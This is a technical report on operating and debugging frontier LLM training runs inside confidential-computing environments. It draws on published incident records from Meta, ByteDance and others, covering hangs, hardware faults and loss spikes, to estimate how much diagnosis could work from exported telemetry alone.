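# Operating and debugging frontier training runs without operator access to plaintext

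## Background: how training runs are operated and what a trusted environment hides

Laboratories train large language models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), in runs that can last for months. Hardware and software fail throughout, and engineers keep a run going by reading its logs, training loss curve, crash dumps, timing traces and records of stalled communication. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that make a program's memory unreadable to whoever administers the machine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer versions of it in their clouds. A laboratory that trained a model this way could hide the weights, the training data and every intermediate result from the people who run the machines and, in the strictest form, from its own engineers. If those engineers could no longer find out why a run had stopped, that might explain better than any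 hardware limit why confidential training lags behind confidential inference, the running of a finished model.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides the cycle on a single GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, the model's layers turn a batch of text into predictions. The loss is a single number that measures the gap between those predictions and the real text. The backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. Recent batches run from about 4 million to 60 million tokens (word fragments), far more than one GPU can process at once, so many copies of the model each take a share of the batch. Before the update, the copies exchange and sum their gradients so that they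 all make the same change to their weights. On a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs at Meta, a normal step takes about 20 seconds, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

During a training step, GPU memory holds the weights, the gradients, the optimizer's state and the activations, which are the intermediate layer outputs that the backward pass will need. In a common set-up described by Hugging Face, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A model of 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes before counting activations, while one H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 80. These tensors (arrays of numbers) and the training data are plaintext whenever they are unencrypted. The GPU has to work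 on them in that form because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still far too slow for models of this size.

### Why one stalled rank stops thousands

No single GPU can hold the model, so engineers split it and the work on each batch across many processes. Each process is called a rank and usually drives one GPU. Ranks exchange tensors through collectives, which are operations that a whole group of ranks must join, such as summing gradients. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a guide to debugging stalls from the developers of the most common training framework, states that all ranks in a group must issue matching collectives in the same order. If they do not, the operation never completes.

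One rank can hang an entire training run. If it runs out of training data slightly before the others and leaves the training loop one iteration early, its peers enter the next collective and wait for it, other groups wait for those peers, and soon the whole cluster is idle although almost all of it is healthy. After a set time, ten minutes by default in PyTorch, a watchdog process raises an error, but the rank that first reports the timeout is rarely the one at fault. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in finding the source of slowdowns and of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns a wrong number without any error. A slow rank lengthens the step for every rank. A wrong gradient, once summed with the rest, also reaches every rank, and the sum can't be used to trace where it came from.

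Engineers recover from a failure by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer state and anything else the job needs to resume. Checkpoints for large models take up terabytes, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites typical intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps between saves to remote storage. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU sends every rank back to the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues assume a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs and a recovery of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 percent, for useful work. Their method restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed machine, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80 percent.

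These figures show why operators want to read so much data. While they look for the faulty machine, a cluster of this size sits idle or runs below capacity. If they guess wrong, they may restart the job on the same broken hardware or restore a checkpoint that the fault has already corrupted.

### What engineers inspect

This report sorts the signals into two kinds by where their numbers come from. Machine telemetry consists of readings about hardware, timing and traffic, such as a temperature, an error code or the start time of an operation. Model telemetry consists of numbers that software computes from the tensors, such as the loss or the size of the gradient. An export channel is any path by which either kind leaves the protected environment.

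**Logs** are the lines of text that the training program and its libraries print, together with the exit codes of processes that die. Wan and colleagues class a failure as explicit when a message or exit code clearly indicates what went wrong, and they detect such failures in about a minute. A hung job, however, prints nothing until the timeout. Most log lines are machine telemetry, but a programmer can just as easily print a sample of training text or a slice of a weight matrix.

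**Loss curves** plot the training loss, a form of model telemetry with only one number per step. They usually appear next to a measure of how much of the hardware's computing capacity the model is using. Wan and colleagues show both for a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days, restarting sometimes because of faults and sometimes because engineers changed the code. After a code change, the engineers sometimes roll the job back a few steps and check that the new loss values match the old ones bit for bit. Engineers also watch the curve for loss spikes, which are sudden rises that may pass or ruin the run.

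**Crash dumps** are copies of a program's state at the moment it failed. By default, a GPU dump includes the contents of the GPU's memory, which holds the weights, gradients and activations. NVIDIA documents flags that leave out each type of memory, and a setting that writes no dump and records only the kind of error, the position in the program and the chain of function calls. People also use these flags in ordinary debugging. *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from the open-source model-serving project vLLM, recommends settings that skip all the main memory types. It also mentions an option that freezes the GPU at the error, with its memory intact, until someone attaches a debugger. This is the most revealing form of inspection on this list, because the person at the debugger can read anything.

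**Profiler traces** are timelines of a training step. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020) says a trace can list each operation, the shapes of its inputs, the line of source code that called it, the memory it allocated and the GPU's activity while it ran. The profiler collects the GPU data through CUPTI, an NVIDIA library that reads the hardware's tracing facilities. A trace shows when a matrix multiplication ran and how large the matrices were, but not the values in them.

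**Communication state** is the record of which collectives each rank has reached. PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps a rolling list of recent collectives for each rank, with their type, the size and number format of their tensors, the code that issued them, and their state (scheduled, started or completed). Engineers compare the lists from all ranks to find the one that is missing or different. Salpekar and colleagues describe Meta's version, which fetches such data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and typically needs less than a megabyte per GPU. This record also has no tensor contents.

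Two of the five signals contain no tensor values. The loss curve is a heavily condensed summary of tensor values, and logs and dumps contain whichever values their settings allow.

### Trusted environments and confidential mode

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated space whose memory the host system and its administrators cannot read. According to the design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), debugging features such as breakpoints, traces and counters are also off inside the TEE, and the hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software and settings the TEE is running.

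In practice the TEE is often a whole virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor encrypts the memory of such a confidential virtual machine with a key of its own, and that the design treats the host's operating system, administrators and attached devices as possible attackers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the host still creates and destroys the virtual machine and controls its access to resources. An operator who cannot read a training job can therefore still shut it down.

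An attacker could tap the link between a processor and a GPU, so NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the TEE to the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on encryption keys. Data then passes between them through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can see it only in encrypted form. Most of the GPU's own memory, 90 percent in one example, becomes a protected region that the host cannot reach directly. The GPU also signs an attestation report containing its identity, firmware and security settings, which software in the virtual machine can check before it hands over any data. The H100 version that Gu and colleagues examined in 2025 did not support several GPUs working together, which is an obstacle to training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell, the next generation, the protection covers the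 processor, the link to the GPU, the GPU's memory and NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs.

Attestation ties access to exact software, so it affects how a run is operated. A key service can hold the key to the encrypted weights and release it only to a TEE whose attested code matches an approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a well-designed inference program may serve many models and seldom need to change. Training code changes more often. The ByteDance job with 28 runs in ten days would have needed a new approval after each code change, and someone would have had to decide whether a hurried fix could leak anything.

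### Who is kept out

Host exclusion prevents the cloud or data-centre operator from reading a training job's memory, but does not shut out the laboratory's own staff. An engineer at the laboratory can still open a shell, a command line with full rights, inside the confidential virtual machine where the job is running. From there, she can load a checkpoint, print any tensor, or pause the program and step through it. Under staff exclusion, which is stricter, the virtual machine offers her no such shell, and she has to work from whatever the approved software sends out.

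Google sells both arrangements as variants of one product. *Confidential Space images* describes a debug image that gives the workload's operator remote login and root access, and a production image that locks the operator out of the data. Google Cloud advises customers to use the debug image until they trust their code, then switch to the production image before they process anything sensitive. Even then, the operator can see a little machine telemetry, such as the workload's memory usage, if the workload's author has allowed it.

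Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can debug a confidential training run comes from confusing host exclusion with staff exclusion. Under host exclusion alone, an engineer with a shell loses little, since she can still read every number in the model, though some hardware tracing may be off. The administrators are the ones who lose access. Red Hat (2025), writing about confidential containers, notes that the usual commands for opening a shell in a container or reading its logs count as untrusted when the cluster's administrator issues them, and asks how such a workload can be debugged at all. For a large training run this is an inconvenience, and it matters more if the cloud company's staff replace broken machines. Under staff exclusion, the laboratory's engineers lose access too, so nobody can inspect the run's plaintext directly. Showing that confidential training is practical under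 host exclusion therefore doesn't show that it is practical under staff exclusion, nor do the difficulties of staff exclusion count against host exclusion.

### The secrets at stake

The secrets in a training run include the weights and the training data, which leak in different ways. The weights are the most obvious secret, since anyone who copies them has a working model. They are also large. At 2 bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes. The training data may include private or licensed text, and printing even one example can be a breach.

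The third sort is algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes new architectures, training algorithms and ways of curating data, but not weights or raw datasets. Algorithmic insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and because the most valuable can be very short. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that the attention mechanism, which is central to current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

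A cap on outgoing traffic can make the theft of 810 gigabytes slow enough to notice, but a cap that lets a log line through cannot stop telemetry from leaking a sentence. Leaving tensor values out of a profiler trace also helps little, because the input shapes can reveal the model's size. Hugging Face gives the parameter count of a simple transformer, the standard design for language models, as hv + L(12h² + 13h) + 2h, where h is the model's width, v its vocabulary size and L its number of layers. A trace with input shapes can supply all three. The laboratory can judge whether the model's size is worth hiding, but the same trace would also show an unusual layer.

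### Weights hidden from their owner

In a June 2025 paper, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic suggest that owners of dangerous models may want to exclude staff during training. If a model needs protection against the most capable state attackers, they write, its owner may wish to keep the weights confidential from initial pretraining onward, "not directly accessible even to the model owner itself".

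The paper describes two ways to move a model from training to confidential inference without leaving plaintext weights behind. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext weights once an encrypted copy is ready for use, which would let engineers inspect the run while it lasts. Or the owner can train inside a TEE and pass the finished weights directly to confidential inference. The paper treats the design of the second option as out of scope, along with the security of the links between accelerators, which carry the traffic for every collective operation in a large run.

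## Incident records from production: crashes, hangs and slow machines

Meta, ByteDance and the Korean company Lablup have published records of what interrupted their large training runs. None of them reports using confidential mode, so the records show what engineers looked at when they had full access. If they rarely inspected tensors, losing access to them would make debugging only slightly harder.

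### How often runs stop, and why

The oldest record covers 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, for a total of 466. The unexpected ones came about every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues (2026) classify 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Wan and colleagues report on two jobs on 9,600 GPUs each in their paper on ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to keep its runs going.

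| Run | GPUs | Period | Unplanned interruptions | Per 1,000 servers per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, Meta | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3.8 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Dense model, ByteDance | 9,600 | 3 months | 155 | 1.4 | Wan and colleagues |
| Mixture-of-experts model, ByteDance | 9,600 | 1 month | 94 | 2.6 | Wan and colleagues |
| Recurring job, Meta | about 32,000 | not stated | 678 | 2.3 | Salpekar and colleagues |
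| Solar Open, Lablup and partners | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 4.9 | Lablup |

The rates assume eight GPUs per server, except the 2.3, which is Meta's own figure. The ByteDance rows exclude deliberate restarts and count only incidents that ByteRobust resolved, so ByteDance's true rates may be higher. Even so, the five rates are fairly close, given how much the clusters differ in size.

Meta estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is more frequent than its rate at 32,000 GPUs implies. At that rate, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a 100,000-GPU cluster of 12,500 servers would stop about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. Either servers fail more often in the larger cluster or the two figures count different events. Lablup cites another estimate of roughly 30 minutes.

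Hardware causes most unplanned stops, about 78 percent in both Meta records, though the mix of faults has changed. In the Llama 3 run, 148 of the 419 interruptions fell under "faulty GPU" (35 percent, although the paper prints 30.1). In the later run, faulty GPU computation accounted for only 7.4 percent, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixes for specific failures and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory had become the largest cause, at 22.9 percent, followed by devices on PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its other parts, at 18 percent.

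ByteDance's broader count covers about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs of all sizes over three months. Of these incidents, 17.3 percent were restarts that engineers ordered to change code or data. Of the remaining failures, 87 percent produced an error message or exit code, 12 percent were hangs, and about 1 percent were slowdowns or invalid numbers.

Engineers often can't tell from a symptom whether their own code or the infrastructure is at fault. A badly written GPU routine and a broken memory chip, for example, can produce the same error. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program touches GPU memory it isn't allowed to use. The engineers' own code caused 41 of them, and the infrastructure caused the other 21.

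### One hang, step by step

A hang illustrates what engineers can learn without tensors or log messages. Suppose the data loader gets stuck on one rank out of thousands.

On each rank, the CPU queues computations and collectives, and the GPU works through the queue. If one rank gets stuck and its CPU never queues the next collective, the other ranks' GPUs start the operation and wait for that rank. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that carries out collectives, has no check for this case and would wait forever. PyTorch therefore places a marker before and after every collective, and its watchdog regularly checks whether the GPU has passed the second marker.

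After ten minutes, the watchdog on one of the waiting ranks raises an error. The message gives the collective's sequence number, type, number of elements and elapsed time. It also includes a stack trace, but the trace is from the watchdog itself and doesn't show where the training program stopped.

The rank that timed out then alerts all the others over a separate network channel, since the usual one is blocked. On every rank, including the stuck one, a monitoring thread receives the alert and writes Flight Recorder's list of recent collectives to storage. Engineers set the length of this list in advance. At Meta, nearly every dump includes all the ranks. PyTorch also has a setting that kills the process if the watchdog freezes.

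Once the job has ended, engineers line up the lists by group and sequence number. In this example, every rank but one shows the last collective as started, and the remaining rank has no entry for it. That rank is the one to investigate. Other faults leave other patterns:

- If one rank issued a different type of collective from its peers, the code probably took different branches on different ranks.
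- If the sizes or number formats disagree, someone probably passed the wrong arguments.
- If every rank started the collective and none finished it, a brief network fault is likely.

According to PyTorch, almost all the timeouts at Meta come from ranks that have fallen out of step, so a longer timeout would not help. More than 60 percent start on the CPU side, for example in data loading, checkpointing or compilation, and 20 to 30 percent come from the network or hardware. At ByteDance, by contrast, Wan and colleagues attribute 21 of 26 hangs to infrastructure. The samples differ, since three of the four training frameworks in Meta's breakdown serve recommendation systems, while ByteDance's hangs come from very large language-model jobs. The cause of a hang matters in a confidential run because a data-centre operator can replace a network card, but only the laboratory can repair its data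 loader.

Cloud companies already ask customers for these records. Crusoe's *How To Enable NCCL Debug Logging for Collective Timeout Failures* tells customers to send the support team the timeout dump, the full NCCL log and the name of the machine that first reported the error. On the cluster that Lablup describes, five organisations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and a storage vendor, shared one monitoring system and together diagnosed a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. The call stacks in a Flight Recorder dump include the names of functions in the training code, and the tensor sizes show how the laboratory has split the model, so customers who send a dump to a cloud company have accepted disclosing both.

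Records are sometimes not enough to diagnose a failure. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hang at ByteDance in which a GPU became defective, all ranks stopped almost at once and no machine logged an error. Engineers reproduced the fault only after training GPT-2, a small public model, on several machines for more than six hours. This test did not require the secret model or its data.

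### Meta's Fault Analyzer

Since version 2.24, NCCL has included a monitoring subsystem called RAS (reliability, availability and serviceability). It runs by default as an extra thread in every NCCL process. The threads exchange regular messages to detect processes that crash or stop responding, and an engineer can query any thread for a report on the whole job. In an example from NVIDIA, the report for a 32-rank job shows a mismatch warning because 26 ranks have launched operation 6650 and six have not. AMD documents the same kind of report and notes that a job that is communicating normally can also trigger this warning, so only a gap that persists is a sign of a hang.

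By default, RAS answers only queries from the same machine. If staff were excluded, the laboratory's approved software would therefore have to make the query and send out the report.

Meta found RAS inadequate for its largest runs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits. When a hang spreads from one group of ranks to the next, RAS does not adequately separate the original failure from its consequences. RAS also does not record when a collective starts and ends on the GPU, information that Meta's engineers had found very useful for identifying the first collective to fail.

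They added a tracing tool, CollTrace, which records the state of each collective and of the network transfers within it. A second program, Fault Analyzer, works out from these records which collectives are waiting for which. It makes two assumptions:

1. The job has been stuck long enough for every collective that could finish to have finished.
2. If a collective has not started on a rank, it is waiting, directly or indirectly, for the one that is running there.

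Suppose one rank is running collective A with B queued next, while a second rank is already running B. The second rank appears to be stuck in B, but B cannot finish until the first rank gets past A. Fault Analyzer applies this logic across all ranks until it reaches a collective that isn't waiting on any other, which is where the failure began.

Si and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a job on 8,000 GPUs kept restarting, and the training framework's error logs did not show why. Fault Analyzer traced the hang to a summing operation in one of the groups that exchange gradients. The network records for that operation showed which machine had been the first to stop sending data. One of its network cards was broken, and the operations team removed the machine from the job.

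The second example began with a generic timeout that did not identify the collective or the machine responsible. Fault Analyzer found a group in which every rank but one had entered the latest collective. The developer checked the model code and found a bug that made the missing rank hang before it could schedule the operation. Before Meta had this tool, the developer would have added log lines by hand, rerun the job and searched the output. In both cases the tool needed only the order and state of the communication, but the developer had to read the source code to fix the bug. A laboratory may want to keep that code from an outside operator, but would not normally hide it from the people who write it.

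Salpekar and colleagues tested a Meta tool that uses the same kind of reasoning. They injected about 1,500 faults into dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of the resulting hangs. In the rest, it narrowed the search to a few servers that included the faulty one. A full analysis takes less than five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs. Injected faults are probably cleaner than natural ones, so accuracy in daily use may be lower.

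### Slow machines

A slow machine raises no error, so Meta finds it by adding up the time each rank spends in collectives. Healthy ranks arrive early, and the time they spend waiting for the slow rank counts toward their totals. The slow rank arrives last and finishes almost immediately, so the rank with the least time in collectives is usually the slow one.

Lablup's operators did not record such timings for each training step, so they noticed slow servers only when they compared whole sessions. They then kept a suspect server out of the main run by giving it a small job of its own. Three of the 63 servers account for more than half of all exclusions. Slowdowns can also occur on healthy hardware. Lablup cites a study in which slow ranks affected 42.5 percent of jobs, mainly because the work was unevenly divided or because programs paused to clean up memory. Timings can reveal these problems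 too, but fixing them requires changing the training code.

### Recovery without a person

ByteRobust tries the quick remedies first. Background checks query the network, GPUs and operating system every few seconds. They detect a lost GPU in 10 seconds, whereas the job's own timeout would take about ten minutes. If a check points clearly to one machine, ByteRobust removes that machine and starts a spare. Otherwise it stops the job and tests the hardware and connections. If the machines pass, it restarts the job, assuming the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, it reverts the latest code change. As a last resort, it reruns a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines to find the bad one.

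Across 19 large jobs, Wan and colleagues report that removing a machine after a background check resolved 32.5 percent of failures, a plain restart 22.7 percent, reverting code 9.2 percent and the group reruns 1.2 percent. They don't assign the remaining third to any of these methods. Restarts, which require no diagnosis, may be enough more often in smaller clusters. *Leto* (2026) cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent of failures.

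For hangs and slowdowns, ByteRobust collects the call stack of every training process and groups identical ones. It treats the largest groups as healthy, looks for a set of machines that the outliers share, such as those holding successive stages of the same copy of the model, and removes the whole set. During one hang it removed six machines, and several days of stress testing later showed that two of them had defective GPU cores. The method typically discards six or seven healthy machines to remove one or two bad ones. On a job with thousands of GPUs, this wastes less GPU time than leaving the whole job idle until an exact diagnosis is made. It would also suit a confidential run, where exact causes may be harder to establish.

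ByteRobust captures call stacks with py-spy, which reads them from the memory of a running Python program. The output contains no tensors, but anyone with the rights to run py-spy could also read the rest of that memory. Under staff exclusion, the approved software would therefore have to run py-spy and release only the call stacks.

In the two ByteDance jobs on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust resolved 199 of 249 failures by removing machines after its standard checks, 24 by comparing call stacks and 26 by reverting code. The jobs spent up to 97 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. The 249 failures include only those that ByteRobust resolved, so they don't show how many it couldn't handle. Besides machine telemetry, ByteRobust monitors the loss and the size of the gradient, and treats a fivefold jump in either as a sign of a fault.

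How often people have to step in varies widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. At Lablup, people handled 17 of 21 recoveries. Median downtime was 3.3 hours for those and 1.9 hours for the four automatic ones. One manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long delays to failures at night and on weekends. Automatic retries did little to fix persistent faults. Eight of 12 retry sequences failed, and one restarted 30 times in a row without success. In another case, new hardware could not join the cluster for hours because nobody had renewed its GPU licences.

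Diagnosing a failure by hand takes far longer than an automatic check. At ByteDance, locating the source of a failure takes 2 to 15 minutes when there is a clear error message, but one communication hang took engineers more than an hour and a half. Wang cites an average of over half an hour to find a faulty machine manually, and says it sometimes takes days.

### How much machine telemetry could handle

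The table below shows what engineers read for each class of fault in these accounts.

| Fault | Records that engineers read | Plaintext? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure with an error code | Driver error codes, operating-system log, temperature, link status | No |
| Crash with a message | Logs, exit codes, call stacks, then source code | Not necessarily, but a log line or memory dump can contain it |
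| Hang | Lists of collectives, network records, call stacks | No |
| Slow machine | Time spent in collectives, call stacks, overall speed | No |
| Loss spike or silent data corruption | Loss, gradient size, sometimes weights and checkpoints | Sometimes |

Meta's count of 678 interruptions is the best basis for estimating how many can be handled without plaintext, because its categories are narrow. Failures of memory, devices, disks, network, cooling and the operating system, together with reboots and maintenance, account for 475 interruptions, or 70 percent, and machine telemetry should be enough to handle them. Collective timeouts and faulty GPU computation account for another 111. If communication records and hardware tests can locate those faults too, the share rises to 86 percent. The remaining 14 percent consists of software bugs, numerical faults and a few unknown causes. A call stack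 is often enough to find a bug, so engineers would need plaintext for only some of these interruptions.

By the same sorting, machine telemetry could handle 48 to 85 percent of unplanned interruptions in the Llama 3 run. The range is wide because "faulty GPU" might mean anything from a dead card to one that returns wrong numbers. For ByteDance's 19 jobs, the minimum is about 55 percent, based on removing machines and restarting. Together, the records suggest that telemetry could handle at least half of unplanned interruptions, and probably 70 to 85 percent.

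The share would be smaller if measured in engineers' time. Numerical faults caused only 5.5 percent of the interruptions in Meta's later run, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. Model telemetry or plaintext may therefore matter most in the cases that take longest to investigate.

The estimate is rough for other reasons too. These companies chose to publish, mostly in papers presenting their own tools, and may have had better results than companies that didn't. They also count different things. ByteDance includes deliberate restarts in its main table, and Lablup relies mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which miss some network faults and slowdowns. Above all, the estimate assumes that a machine in confidential mode would still produce the same error codes, timings and call stacks, which none of these runs tested.

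## Case reports of faults in the numbers, the data and the code

Losing access to plaintext should hinder debugging most when the cause of a fault is in tensors, training text or code. Developers have published accounts of more than a dozen such faults, mostly in models whose weights they released. The accounts usually include what engineers noticed first and what they examined next, so readers can judge how much of the diagnosis would have been possible from exported numbers alone.

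### Rewinding after a loss spike

The oldest remedy for a loss spike is to restart from an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data, which works even if nobody knows the cause. Google's engineers did this in 2022 on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, restarting about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the next few hundred batches. The loss did not spike when they trained on those batches from a different checkpoint, so the text alone did not cause the spike. Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B, from the same period, records similar restarts, often with a lower learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights). *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which cites both models, distinguishes a spike's immediate trigger from the underlying instability that makes a model prone to spikes.

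*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training run that relied almost entirely on rewinding. The model, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 375 billion parameters. A monitor reads only the training loss. Every 30 minutes it checks the last 35 minutes, and it rewinds the run if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. The run then resumes from the last checkpoint before the trouble, at most 250 steps back. These thresholds suit only one range of loss values, so engineers have to reset them when the range shifts.

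The run rolled back to a checkpoint older than its latest one 40 times, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, just under 1 percent of pre-training.

Some loss spikes recurred when the run resumed from a checkpoint. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again and resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue. The developers set no limit on such repeats because repeated failures from the same checkpoint alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

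*K2-Horizon* gives no cause for these spikes and describes no inspection of the text or tensors involved. Approved software could follow the same procedure inside a TEE if it exported the loss and accepted a command to resume from a chosen checkpoint. The procedure wastes computation. In the first phase of the run, 69 percent of the spikes occurred on stretches of training that the developers later discarded.

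Other developers have automated the response to spikes. The training software in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, skips an update when it detects a spike and mixes the same data back into later batches at random. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of reading notes, describes a fix for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. When the loss spikes, the software starts choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the router, which limits the slowdown to about 20 percent.

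### Reading the training text

Engineers at the Allen Institute for AI read the training text to investigate spikes in an earlier model in their OLMo series. The loss spiked frequently, and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, spiked even more often. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they examined the batches where spikes occurred and found many long passages that repeated the same few tokens. They could get the step numbers from the loss curve, but not what the text had in common.

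Repeated sequences did not always cause a spike. A passage that set one off in a large model could leave a smaller model unaffected. Reshuffling the data could make a spike disappear, and the same repeated sequences also appeared in batches that caused no trouble. The developers dropped every document in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times, and the training program now leaves any remaining repeats out of the loss. Removing the repeats made gradient spikes rarer but did not stop them, and the gradient norm still grew slowly over the run, as before.

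Someone had to read the batches once to come up with the check, but a program has since run it while the data loads. The developers also measure spikes automatically, scoring them by the percentage of values that are at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000.

It is less clear how much warning the gradient norm gives. In the earlier OLMo model, large jumps in the norm often came before a loss spike. In the K2-Horizon run, the only signal was a rise in the last ten steps before a spike, which the developers suspect is already part of the spike.

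JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, also had trouble with repetitive text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated through all 8,192 positions. The team now filters out any sequence with fewer than 82 distinct tokens.

JetBrains also noticed 16 regularly spaced dips in the loss during each phase of training. Each phase drew on 16 equal files, and the software that prepared them had sorted the sequences by a hash, a short code computed from their contents. Identical sequences therefore ended up next to each other, at about the same place in every file. The number and spacing of the dips already pointed to the layout of the data. A program could have confirmed the cause by searching for duplicates and returning only their positions. JetBrains left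 the duplicates in because removing them was difficult and the dips had no measurable effect on training.

Engineers can read a batch without access to the machines that train on it. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that takes the step number of a spike and extracts the matching batch from the dataset files. JetBrains kept its data in France and streamed finished batches to its training site in the United States. If a laboratory's staff may read the dataset outside the TEE, they need only the step number and the order of the data to find a batch. Excluding staff from the TEE makes this harder when the text itself must be kept secret from them, for example because it belongs to a hospital or another company.

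A training run can also become unstable when the text is not at fault. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports jumps in the loss from which the models did not recover. The jumps occurred with several random orderings of the data and with different ways of splitting it into tokens, and the developers could not link them to any training example. They diagnosed the instability from the weight matrices and reduced it by adjusting the optimizer and the model's architecture. Reshuffling the data is a useful test for a confidential run because the test's only output is a loss curve.

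### Prevention and closer monitoring

Engineers have less need to look at a run whose loss doesn't spike. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a trillion-parameter model, unrelated to K2-Horizon, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot used Muon, an optimizer that helps a model learn more per token than the more common AdamW but is more prone to one kind of instability.

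The instability arises in attention, where the model compares pairs of tokens by multiplying a query vector q by a key vector k. The resulting scores, called logits, can grow until training fails. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. For each head h, the training program records the largest logit in the batch:

S_h = max (q · k) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. If S_h exceeds a limit τ, which was 100 in this run, the program scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys. In the standard form of attention, it multiplies both sets of weights by √(τ/S_h), which multiplies the logit by τ/S_h and brings it back to the limit. In a test model with 53 billion parameters and no such limit, logits quickly passed 1,000. In the full run, they rose to 100, stayed there for a while, and settled at lower values after about 30 percent of the steps.

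This remedy depends on tensor values, but none of them has to leave the machine. The program computes one number per head, acts on it and can then discard it. People had to discover the problem first, but they could study it in the smaller model. A laboratory could do such research outside the TEE, on weights that matter less.

One run without spikes is limited evidence, since Moonshot AI did not train the full model a second time without the limit. More than a year later, K2-Horizon, which used AdamW and a different architecture, still had frequent spikes. Better optimizers can probably reduce the need to look at plaintext, but developers can't yet count on a run without spikes.

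*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which also used Muon, had only one spike, and its developers credit detailed monitoring for this. The 4,096 GPUs send nearly 6 million messages per step, about 1,500 each, with readings such as gradient norms and the distribution of tokens among experts. These readings revealed that in some layers, one or two experts were producing larger and larger outputs while the loss barely changed. The problem was obvious from the ratio of the largest expert output to the median, and the developers fixed it by capping values inside the experts.

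In early experiments, the same developers saw sharp spikes from which the loss never recovered. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, which suggested a rounding problem. Simulations showed that one part of the optimizer could occasionally produce extreme values in a coarse 16-bit number format. The developers switched that part to a more precise 16-bit format, and the spikes did not return. Scalars were enough to detect both faults, but detection required far more of them than a loss curve contains, and each additional scalar could reveal something about the model.

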